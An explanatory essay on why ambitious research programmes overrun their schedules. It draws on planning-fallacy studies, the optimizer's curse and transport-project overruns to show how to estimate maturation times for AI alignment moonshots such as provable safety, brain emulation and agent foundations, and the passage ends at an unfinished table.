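# Schedule overruns in ambitious research programmes, and how to estimate the time alignment moonshots need

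## What a schedule estimate for a research programme has to state

Ambitious research programmes usually take longer than their founders say they will, and some never finish. Examples include fusion energy, spaceflight and large public works. The question of how long such work will take also arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much alignment research makes modest improvements to existing systems, but a few programmes, often called moonshots, attempt a solution from the ground up through mathematics, neuroscience or a new theory of what an agent is. Their supporters accept that the work may take decades.

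The length of a moonshot matters to people outside it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, uses a simple game-theoretic model to ask when rival AI developers would agree to take a slow but safe route. If they expect the route to need thirty years of research and to yield only 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI along the way, none of them wants the agreement. At thirteen years and 6%, cooperating becomes a rational choice. In this crude model, a schedule estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can change whether developers cooperate.

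### Three kinds of alignment programme

Provable safety research aims for computer-checked mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. It extends formal verification, the practice of proving by machine-checked logic that a system meets a written specification. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe three parts that such a guarantee needs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. They think the effort is worthwhile because testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about a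 quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, they argue, and a world model at least writes them down. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can model the world accurately enough for the proof to mean much.

Brain emulation means a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's function from its measured structure and activity. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described the basic method: scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run it. The approach is attractive partly because nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks, as long as the data on its components and their local rules were good enough. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation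 Report 2025*, list supporters' motives as insight into perception and memory, faster testing of psychiatric treatments, and AI systems built like human minds, which might be easier to align with human values. A sceptical 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, adds the hope that emulations could multiply the thinking of trusted people during a dangerous period, though its author doubts that emulation will arrive early enough to help. Schons argues for the programme in a 2026 essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, but reports being less certain now about AI risk, which was originally the main motive. Schons thinks the scientific value may be greater anyway.

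Agent theory, also called agent foundations, is mathematical research on what agents, goals and concepts are. If it succeeds, its definitions and theorems would let engineers say what an AI system is trying to do and why they expect it to behave well in untested situations. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and uses chess to explain it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by searching a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess program. Soares and Fallenstein believe that general intelligence still lacks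 a comparable description, and that the search for one is worth starting whether smarter-than-human systems are ten years away or a hundred. *The Plan*, an essay by another researcher in the field, argues against relying on gradual improvement by comparing it to extending the range of gliders, which would never get anyone to the moon.

### Maturation time and its four stages

Maturation time is the time from now until a research programme delivers a result that people can use for its stated purpose. It has four stages: someone finds the idea, the team proves it on a small case such as a short program or a worm's brain, engineers bring it to full scale, and people outside the programme adopt it.

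The length of each stage depends on different things. Nobody can schedule an insight. Solving a small case takes a few skilled people, while working at full scale takes money, equipment and labour in amounts that may grow faster than the problem does. Adoption depends on customers and regulators, who have their own priorities. So finishing one stage quickly is only weak evidence that a team will finish the next one quickly.

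Formal verification has succeeded on a small scale, but that success did not show how long the engineering stage would take. A programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, built software from verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, and put it on real machines, among them a manned helicopter. The verified components withstood sustained attack by hired testers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis that replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026, Ammann takes this as evidence that the method works in principle, but adds that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

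Brain research shows something similar. Scientists published the first wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986. Four decades later, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm, and according to Schons the best recordings still capture only about half of its neurons at once. Meanwhile, the cost of mapping a neuron's connections in small organisms fell from about $16,500 to about $100, but that does not make it any easier to record neurons in a crawling worm.

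Estimates can also be too long. Agent theorists call the work between having a correct theory and having a method that works on real systems the theory-practice gap. *The Plan* expects most of the work of understanding to go into crossing this gap, but predicts that crossing it will be very hard only the first few times, much as one working field-effect transistor made other solid-state devices easier to build. If that is right, an estimate of the wait for the tenth application based on the wait for the first will be too long.

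Dalrymple's original thesis treated the later stages as answers to separate doubts. Some people think nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, and a tool for writing specifications answers that doubt. Others accept that safety can be specified but think that training a system to satisfy the specification would never be economically competitive. A success in simulation answers them. Others expect that firms would ignore such a system even if it were competitive, and only a working deployment in some organisation answers that.

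A programme can even drop a planned stage. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme because it judged that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain the needed abilities soon by themselves (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It moved £18 million to the mathematical tools. Any 2024 estimate of how long the cancelled work would take no longer applies to the programme.

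### The completion criterion

Before making an estimate, a forecaster has to choose a completion criterion, the observable result that counts as finishing the programme. For example, a hypothetical team sets out in January 2027 to build a tool that proves that the software in a hospital infusion pump can never make the pump deliver an overdose. The team's leader could give any of three completion dates, depending on the criterion.

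| Completion criterion | What an observer would see | Date | Maturation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The tool proves one pump's software safe in a simulator | January 2030 | 3 years |
| Working tool | Engineers outside the team verify five commercial pumps without help | January 2035 | 8 years |
| General use | Most new pumps on sale carry a proof that regulators accept | January 2044 | 17 years |

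An enthusiast who says this programme will mature in 2030 and a critic who says 2044 may agree on every fact about it. The programme's stated purpose determines which date is its maturation time. The 2030 demonstration is enough if the aim is to show sceptics that such proofs are possible, but if the aim is to reduce overdoses, the programme will have delivered nothing usable by then.

Real programmes leave at least as much room for different definitions of success. Sandberg and Bostrom listed nine success criteria for brain emulation, from an inventory of the brain's parts to a true continuation of the original person. Between these are an emulation with the full range of human behaviour, one recognisable as a particular individual, and one that could fill a normal human job. Sandberg and Bostrom analysed only the levels up to the recognisable individual because they found the higher ones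 poorly understood and hard to measure. The interviewer in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) asked about the version that could fill a job. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from data on many brains, without any individual's memories. According to the sceptical memo, most current forecasts also assume fixed connections between neurons, and an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for minutes but could not learn. It might satisfy a neuroscientist but would be of little use to someone who wanted a trusted colleague in software.

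The range is wider still for provable safety. Dalrymple and colleagues grade safety specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything humans might want in every context). Level 3 consists of hand-written specifications for limited properties, which engineers who design automatic controllers already produce routinely. The programme has therefore partly finished or may never finish, depending on the level it aims for. ARIA's funding runs to the end of 2027, but that date marks the end of a grant rather than the expected end of the research. Ammann defines success in the narrow sense as credible proof points by then, and expects other people to build the most consequential applications afterwards.

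Agent theory gives an observer the least to look for. Becoming "less confused about agency" is a reasonable goal for a researcher, but it doesn't work as a completion criterion because no outsider can check it. *The Plan* also proposes a more concrete goal: an instrument that would measure the abstractions inside a trained AI system as reliably as a thermometer measures temperature. A forecaster could at least estimate when such an instrument would be ready.

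### Two views and a range of dates

Once the criterion is fixed, there are two ways to estimate the time. An inside view is an estimate built from the steps of the particular plan. The pump team lists its tasks, gives each a duration and arrives at eight years for the working tool. An outside view is an estimate built from the results of similar past projects, ignoring, at least at first, whatever makes this plan special.

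An inside view, which adds up the time needed for each step in a plan, allows no time for steps the plan omits. Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report, told MIRI that the report was not a roadmap, because it dealt almost exclusively with collecting structural data and did not address how to work out what an unknown system is computing. Even a careful sum of the listed steps would have allowed no time for that problem. Inside views are also prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own task will take less time than similar past tasks took. Some forecasters correct for this by lengthening their estimates. *The Plan* estimates that putting together a makeshift alignment method from existing knowledge would take under twelve months, but allows 18 to 24.

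The schedule ratio makes such corrections explicit. It is actual duration divided by planned duration, so that a project planned for four years which took six has a ratio of 1.5. Suppose the pump team finds ten finished projects that built comparable tools, with these ratios:

0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.6, 4.0

Five of the ten projects finished within 1.5 times their planned duration, which for an eight-year plan means twelve years. Eight finished within 2.0 times, or sixteen years. A programme has a 50% chance of finishing by its P50 date and an 80% chance of finishing by its P80 date. Counted from January 2027, the pump team's P50 is January 2039 and its P80 is January 2043. The team's own date of January 2035 allows for no overrun, and only two of the ten projects finished on time.

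That calculation leaves out projects that never finished. If the team learns of two projects that backers abandoned, the P50 barely moves, to late 2039. But reaching 80% of the twelve projects now requires counting all ten that finished, including the one that took four times as long as planned, so the P80 jumps to January 2059. With a third abandoned project, only 77% finish, so there is no P80.

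A single date doesn't show how likely the team thinks it is to finish by then. "January 2035" might be its best case, a date it gives itself an even chance of meeting, or one it feels nearly sure of, so readers can't tell whether a four-year delay would be bad luck or the normal result. Schons does better by adding 20 to 50 years of possible delay to the date for a human emulation, but doesn't say how likely the delay is. *The Plan* gives better than even odds of success "in time", meaning before advanced AI arrives, but gives no date of its own.

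### Estimates that depend on funding

"Ten years if funded" describes a world in which the money arrives. "Ten years" describes the actual world, where the money may come late or never. Suppose the pump team's twelve-year P50 assumes full funding from the start, the chance of getting that funding is 40%, and a team without it has a 5% chance of finishing in the same twelve years. The chance that the working tool exists by January 2039 is then

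0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.23

The probability has fallen from 50% to less than 25%. The team can still publish its conditional figure if it states the condition, and a funder will find that figure more useful than the unconditional one because the funder controls the condition. The estimate would then read: "With full funding from January 2027, there is a 50% chance that a tool outside engineers can use unaided will exist by January 2039, and an 80% chance that it will exist by January 2043."

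Forecasts of brain emulation show how easily the funding condition on an estimate gets lost. Schons's figures for mice and humans apply only if an emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons succeeds first, which would probably take around $100 million. The mouse would then cost about a billion dollars and the first human emulation tens of billions. The sceptical memo puts present spending on emulation at probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year. It broadly agrees with Schons's timeline, but describes the outlook as contingent on investment staying near its present level. Much the same dates are therefore given for two very different levels of spending.

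## Why people underestimate how long their own work will take

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. *Beware the ‘inside view’* describes how Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team discussed this for a few minutes, then carried on as before. They finished the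 book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Minutes earlier, Fox's estimate had been as optimistic as the rest. He knew the record of other teams but hadn't connected it with his forecast. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints an earlier version of the story, in which Kahneman adds that the people in the room had professional expertise in forecasting and that none of them questioned Fox's figures. Those figures implied a P50 of nine and a half years, if finishing times were spread evenly between seven and ten years, and no P80, because only 60% of such teams finished. Kahneman warns that the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years was a fluke. A single story also can't show how common the mistake is.

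Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this mistake the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for DARPA that they published in 1979. They argued that people favour the inside view even when they have little reliable information to base it on. A building is finished on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery and no freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but a project that faces ten independent setbacks, each with a 10% chance of happening, has only a 35% chance of avoiding them all. Planners who add time for delays usually add too little, because they stay anchored to their original estimate. Knowing a project well can make matters worse, because the project then seems unique and the record of others irrelevant.

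### Forecasts and results for student theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross ran the best-known test in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the last semester of an honours thesis and asked them for three forecasts of when they would hand it in. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

| Forecast | Average predicted days | Average actual days | Students who finished by their date |
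|---|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The best estimates give a schedule ratio of about 1.6. That is on the low side, because the averages leave out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later. About half the students met their worst-case date, so it was roughly a P50. Students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, so the forecasts were much better at ranking the theses by how long they would take than at predicting when each would be finished.

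Buehler and colleagues found the same bias in everyday tasks. Students expected to finish pieces of academic work in 5.8 days on average but took 10.7. They expected jobs such as fixing a bicycle to take 5.0 days but took 9.2. They were about 70–74% sure of meeting their predicted dates, but met only around 40% of them. Telling some students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which counts against the idea that they were merely trying to look efficient. Deadlines strongly affected when students finished. Of the 62 whose academic task had an outside deadline, 81% met it, but only 39% finished by the date they had predicted.

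Observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish a task. Students given one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer tutorial predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Observers who read about those students, including the students' own predictions, expected them to take 8.5 days. Counting errors in either direction, the observers' forecasts were off by an average of 2.7 days and the students' by 1.8, although the difference was not statistically significant.

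### Four explanations

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people underestimate because they imagine how the work will go and ignore how similar work went. To test this explanation, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Plans for doing the work made up 71% of their thoughts, possible obstacles 3% and past experience 7%. When asked about a time they had finished late, the students blamed more temporary and more specific causes than they did for a friend's lateness. These findings fit the explanation well, but students who mentioned the past did not make significantly better forecasts. So few mentioned it that the comparison was a weak test.

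Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people use their memories of past tasks to predict how long a task will take, but remember those tasks as shorter than they were. In *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (2007), Roy and Christenfeld reported two experiments in which people made similar errors when remembering and predicting durations. Experience with the task and a delay before the estimate also affected remembered and predicted durations in the same way. People did not underestimate tasks that were new to them, which is what we would expect if faulty memories cause underestimation.

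Poor memory cannot fully explain these underestimates, though. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported that about two thirds of their past projects had finished later than expected, so they remembered being late. The two explanations may partly concern different quantities. For example, someone can misremember how many hours an essay took and, separately, forget to allow for the days when they will not work on it.

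People also leave out parts of the job when they estimate it. According to Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Kruger and Evans (2004) found that people who first list the steps of a task give longer estimates and show less of the planning fallacy. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes an experiment in which people estimated how long they would need to format a document. The average estimate was eight and a half minutes without reminders, and about thirteen when people were reminded of components such as italics and special characters.

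Even a planner who lists every step and understands each one correctly can underestimate the total by adding up the most likely time for each step. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out in *When 2 + 2 should be 5* that planners can safely add up only average times. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of taking two months and a 30% chance of taking five. The most likely time for each step is two months, so the planner would estimate twenty months in total. But the average time is 2.9 months, so the expected total is twenty-nine months.

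The last explanation is that people want to be finished and believe what they want. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking plays a part, but noted that underestimates often occur even when they carry a penalty. The cautious observers in the tutorial experiment had no stake in an early finish, which fits this explanation. However, they also couldn't picture the student's week in detail, and they mentioned possible obstacles about four times as often as the students did. Other comparisons favour it less. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, people asked how long they would take to build a computer stand were no more optimistic than people asked about the average person. In a study of voicemail tasks, experienced observers were even more optimistic than the novices doing the work. Wanting to finish may add to the error, but the error can arise without it. (Planners who knowingly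 give a low figure are a different matter, taken up in the next section.)

### When people overestimate

*Backward planning*, a paper on how the order of planning affects forecasts, notes that researchers have documented underestimates for many personal, academic and work-related tasks. However, in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks of one to fifteen minutes and found that people tended to overestimate those that took less than two minutes and underestimate the longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting.

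Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, reviewed research on how people predict the time their work will take, across psychology, engineering and management. Their later book reports that the review found no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate, and that the typical average error was 20–30%. Laboratory tasks showed little bias, perhaps because little can go wrong in a laboratory. In software development, people were unbiased or too pessimistic about small tasks, but projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20%. A two-hour job can run six hours over but can't finish six hours early, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that work seems always to run late partly because people remember the huge overruns.

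People's estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, asked some software professionals how much work a job required and others how much they could complete in a given number of hours. The second question produced much lower estimates for the same work. Research funders often ask something close to the second question, since a grant usually fixes the money and the end date, and the applicant says what will be ready by then.

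### How well the remedies work

Researchers have tested several ways of making forecasts more realistic. The first four rows below come from Buehler and colleagues and compare each remedy with ordinary forecasts of the same task. The last two come from Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's book.

| Remedy | Average bias, without → with remedy | Average size of error, without → with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall similar past tasks | 1.3 → 1.0 days too early | 1.8 → 2.0 days |
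| Recall them and connect them to this task | 1.3 → 0.1 days too early | 1.8 → 1.9 days |
| Ask an outsider | 1.3 days too early → 1.7 days too late | 1.8 → 2.7 days |
| Imagine that everything goes badly | 21.6 → 6.9 days too early | 22.6 → 23.2 days |
| Use a checklist of activities | 38% → 10% too low | Smaller with the checklist |
| Estimate small office tasks separately | 13–26% → 0–8% too low | Smaller when estimated separately |

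Remembering the past did almost nothing by itself to improve the students' predictions. The students who improved had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and then describe a plausible way that could happen. In that group, 60% finished by their predicted date, compared with 29% of those who forecast without help. But their predictions were no closer on average to the actual date, because some students had become too pessimistic. Their errors cancelled those of students who were still too optimistic, which is good enough for an organisation that cares about the average of many projects but does little for someone who needs to know when a single project will finish.

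In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) made people's forecasts more accurate in all three experiments by giving them real durations in place of remembered ones. In the first two, students learned before forecasting how long they had actually taken on a similar task, such as counting paper or writing an essay. In the third, people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades learned how long others had taken on average.

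The evidence on breaking a task into parts is less consistent. Doing so tends to raise the estimate whether or not it was too low, so it improves estimates for jobs that people underestimate and worsens them for jobs that people overestimate. In another experiment with office tasks, forecasts were already 2–5% too high, and estimating the parts separately raised them to 9–10% too high. The checklist comparison was between projects that did and did not use checklists, and better-run projects may be more likely to use them. Carney (2023) reports in a conference poster that listing the parts raises estimates only when people attribute the uncertainty to chance rather than to a lack of knowledge. If that holds up, listing the parts is less likely to help research programmes, where the main uncertainty is usually whether an idea will work at all.

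Imagining failure is less effective than its popularity suggests. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite at least two studies in which thinking about past or future problems did not improve forecasts. Asking for a long list of risks may even make people more optimistic, because those who struggle to think of a twelfth risk can take the difficulty as a sign that the project is safe. A simpler method that worked better was to have software professionals estimate the time under ideal conditions first, and then the most likely time. This raised their estimates by 30%, which was more realistic in that setting.

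Findings conflict on whether group discussion makes estimates more realistic. The Psychologist, summarising work by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, reports that people who estimated in groups thought more about their strengths, and that the researchers advise collecting individual forecasts and combining them. Software professionals, however, gave higher and more realistic estimates after talking, apparently because the group noticed activities that individuals had missed. In one procedure that combines private estimates with discussion, everyone reveals their estimate at the same moment, and those with the highest and lowest explain their reasons. This cut the median error from 50% to 33% in one software company.

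### From student theses to ten-year programmes

Nobody has compared researchers' forecasts for a ten-year programme, made with and without a remedy for underestimation, with how long the programme took. The ratio of 1.6 from the Waterloo study is no guide to how far an alignment programme will overrun, because a decade is about 65 times as long as the average thesis in that study took from the telephone call.

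The arithmetic of setbacks also applies to long programmes, since it doesn't depend on psychology, and they have more steps at which something can go wrong. Expertise seems to offer little protection against underestimating. Fox was an expert in the kind of project he misjudged, and Kahneman and Tversky cite similar errors by engineers estimating repairs to power stations. In the software figures, bias also seems to grow with the size of the job, although extending that trend from hundreds of hours to decades is a guess.

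Other findings may not carry over to alignment moonshots. Students finished most of their coursework on time because somebody else had set a deadline, and a programme without one could drift much further. Misremembering how long past work took should matter less, because hardly anyone has several completed brain emulation programmes to base an estimate on. Students can also always hand in a thesis, even a bad one, whereas researchers in agent theory may be trying to prove a theorem that is false.

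Research of this kind also lacks the past cases that the better remedies need. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no relevant record behind it. They thought the expert in such cases has only the details of the problem to go on. For development projects, they suggested partly solving this by comparing overruns as percentages. Two projects in different technologies may have nothing in common in length or cost, but a forecaster can still compare how far each departed from its plan.

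## Selection of optimists and strategic misrepresentation in research proposals

A published schedule can be far too short even when nobody commits the planning fallacy. Suppose ten teams apply to a funder with different plans, each of which would actually take 20 years. Each team's estimate is as likely to be too long as too short, and the errors follow a log-normal distribution with σ = 0.5, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 12 and 33 years. The funder wants results soon and picks the team with the shortest estimate.

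On average, the lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations below the middle. The winning schedule is therefore typically about

20 × e^(−0.5 × 1.54) ≈ 9.3 years

The programme then takes 20 years, more than twice as long as planned. Nobody lied, and the ten estimates taken together were about right, but outsiders see only the one that won. The winning schedule gets shorter as more teams apply.

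| Teams applying | Winner's distance below the middle (standard deviations) | Winning schedule | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 years | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 13.1 years | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.2 years | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.3 years | 2.2 |

Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They borrowed the term "postdecision surprise" from Harrison and March (1984) for the gap between what a decision maker expects from the chosen option and what they get. Under the curse, the surprise is on average a disappointment. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also works for schedules. If a funder picks the programme with the shortest estimate, that estimate is no longer than the one for the truly fastest programme. The fastest programme's estimate is right on average, and the chosen programme can't be faster than the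 fastest one. So the chosen programme will, on average, take at least as long as estimated, and usually longer.

The example is close to the worst case, because the ten programmes are equally long and their estimates differ only by error. If some programmes really are faster, the shortest estimate is more likely to belong to one of them. This reduces the expected disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects an error in their simulation of three options. When the options' true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as in the original paper. When they lie two apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05.

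Shared errors also weaken the effect. If ten brain emulation teams all assume the same date for a new microscope, a mistake about that date shortens all ten schedules equally. The funder's chosen schedule will still contain the mistake, but picking the shortest adds little to it.

### Who joins a programme

Researchers choose which programmes to join before funders choose which to fund. Suppose 100 researchers consider joining a programme that needs 20 years. Their estimates are unbiased, with the same spread as before, and they join only if they expect a result within 15 years. About 28 of them join, and their median estimate is just under twelve years. These 28 write the plans and answer journalists' questions. Asking more members of the team doesn't help much, because all of them joined expecting a result within 15 years. If the more doubtful members later leave, the team's average estimate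 gets even shorter, although nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, point out that a traffic forecast for a large project can cost several hundred thousand euros, so a project gets one only after somebody has judged it promising. They doubt that anyone ever sees an unscreened list of projects.

How strongly the selection of optimists affects alignment moonshots depends on why people join them. Some people work on problems they don't expect to be solved during their careers, because they think the work matters or they like the mathematics. Proponents can also be cautious about timing. Schons, for example, argues for brain emulation but allows for decades of delay.

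### Estimates that people shorten on purpose

Strategic misrepresentation means knowingly giving an overly favourable estimate to win approval or money. The best-known statistical argument that it happens concerns the cost of transport projects. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated and actual costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of cases and were 28% higher on average. The researchers included only projects with available data, which they thought probably made the overruns look smaller than they were.

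They reached their conclusion by elimination. If honest technical errors caused the overruns, they argued, overestimates would be about as common as underestimates, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. But most of the errors were underestimates, and costs overran about as much at the end of the 70-year period as at the start. Optimism might explain one inexperienced planner's low estimates, but they found it hard to believe that a whole profession had failed to learn. Because low estimates win approval and the penalties for being wrong are small, they concluded that lying was the best explanation, though they accepted that they had not proved it conclusively.

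The first step of this argument fails if decision makers choose projects by their estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed this with 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects overran their costs by about 15%. At 50%, they overran by about 30%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so honest errors and ordinary selection could produce overruns of that size. Selection could also explain why overruns didn't shrink over decades of practice, since the effect lasts as long as estimates are uncertain and projects that look cheap are chosen. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that none of this shows that planners were honest.

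Testimony is better evidence of intent. Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects, and they repeatedly told him that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had reluctantly raised the passenger forecasts and lowered the cost forecasts several times for a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the finished project disappointed, the politician told the press that the staff had made a big mistake. Wachs wrote that many forecasters were deeply distressed by the conflict between forecasting honestly and satisfying their superiors, but he acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial.

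Forecasters can produce biased forecasts without meaning to. *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters* draws on interviews with 29 forecasters in the United States and Canada. Those most likely to introduce bias assumed that their work had little influence on decisions. Some were disillusioned by this and others complacent, and the bias seemed to be an unintended result of their attitude.

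The evidence is thinner for research programmes. Wachs's interviews concerned grants for public transport, and the figures that planners altered were costs and passenger numbers. Pielke gives an example from research and development in *Against Mathiness*. In the early 1990s he helped to estimate that a space shuttle launch cost about $1.1 billion, or $1.7 billion with development included. These estimates were three to four times what NASA had told Congress, but the gap is in cost rather than schedule, and it doesn't show what anyone at NASA believed.

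Applicants for research money have the same reason to promise early results as cities have to promise cheap railways. But neither that incentive nor a late finish is evidence that an applicant misled anyone. A short duration can also be an honest part of an argument, as the thirteen-year route is in Dalrymple's model of cooperation between AI developers.

### The dispute over causes

Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and others think that explanations based on lying and optimism miss what happens in real projects. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* reports that Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui contrast "psycho-strategists", such as Flyvbjerg, with "evolutionists", who attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope between its start and its completion. The Los Angeles Blue Line, for example, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after the original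 plan, so part of the extra cost paid for a safer line than the one first estimated.

The critics also object to the baseline, the estimate against which researchers measure an overrun. Flyvbjerg's group uses the budget at the decision to build, while Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the later budget at the signing of contracts. The choice also affects measures of schedule overrun. If a research programme promises ten years at approval, extends its plan to 15 once work has begun, and finishes in 16, it is 60% late by the first plan and 7% late by the second. *The cost performance of transportation projects* (Love, Sing and colleagues, 2019) uses data from a Hong Kong authority to compare final accounts with estimates from several stages. *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) argues that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport rests on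 flawed methods.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, replied that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract price is right for judging a contractor, but the people who approved the project had only the earlier budget when they made their decision. Overruns are also common when measured from the contract, as they were for 55 of 58 Australian projects in one of Love's own samples. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also argued that planners know from experience that a project's scope grows, yet keep leaving that growth out of their estimates. Flyvbjerg's 2002 paper had already described "salami tactics", in which promoters introduce costs and risks one slice at a time.

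The 2018 reply is convincing about the baseline. Research funders also decide on the basis of the first schedule, so that is the schedule to test. Its explanation of the cause is less convincing. A planner who left out the safer crossings may have hidden them, overlooked them, or won approval over more careful rivals because the plan omitted them. The reply also repeats the argument that honest errors would be overestimates about as often as underestimates, which Eliasson and Fosgerau had answered five years earlier.

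Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, describe the science as "far from settled". They note the critics' arguments that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic and that estimating in groups may reduce individual bias. Their assessment carries some weight because the team includes researchers from both sides of the debate. Cantarelli had co-written the 2018 reply, and Jeffrey Pinto had argued, alongside Ika and Love, that bias and error both contribute.

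### The case for optimism

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating difficulties can be useful. He thought people also underestimate their own ingenuity, so if they foresaw every obstacle they would turn down projects they were able to complete. Under his "hiding hand" principle, a team discovers the obstacles only once it is committed and has to find a way round them. The Sydney Opera House, for example, cost about 15 times its estimate, but few people now regret that it was built. *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy* (Ika, Pinto and Love, 2022) treats the hiding hand and the planning fallacy as the two main theories of how projects turn out.

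If Hirschman's principle holds in general, benefits as well as costs should tend to exceed the plan. Flyvbjerg tested this in 2016 on a database of 2,062 projects that covered both, and found that planners usually underestimated costs and overestimated benefits. Selection may explain part of this result, since benefits also fell short in the Swedish simulation, where the forecasts were unbiased. A comparison with forecasts can also miss benefits that nobody predicted, which may matter more in basic research than in railways. Still, ingenuity evidently doesn't rescue the average project. Even if Hirschman was right, his principle would justify starting a project without making its schedule more believable.

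Another defence is that tight targets make people work faster. Some of the forecasters Wachs interviewed said they gave low figures to save public money, because contractors would spend whatever the budget allowed. Deadlines do affect behaviour, and the Waterloo students met most of those set by other people. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered in 2002 that a falsely low cost can lead a government to approve a project that isn't worth building, or to choose it over a better one. In research, a programme that promises results in ten years can take money from a rival that honestly promised fifteen.

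A team can keep the benefit of a tight target by giving the funder a separate forecast. The infusion-pump team in the first section could work towards January 2035 while telling its funder that the P50 is January 2039.

### Telling the causes apart and correcting for them

Error, selection and misrepresentation all make schedules too short, so a reader can't tell the cause of an overrun from its size. To identify the cause, the reader needs other estimates, such as those in rejected proposals or those team members made in private.

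| Cause | What the other estimates look like | Correction |
|---|---|---|
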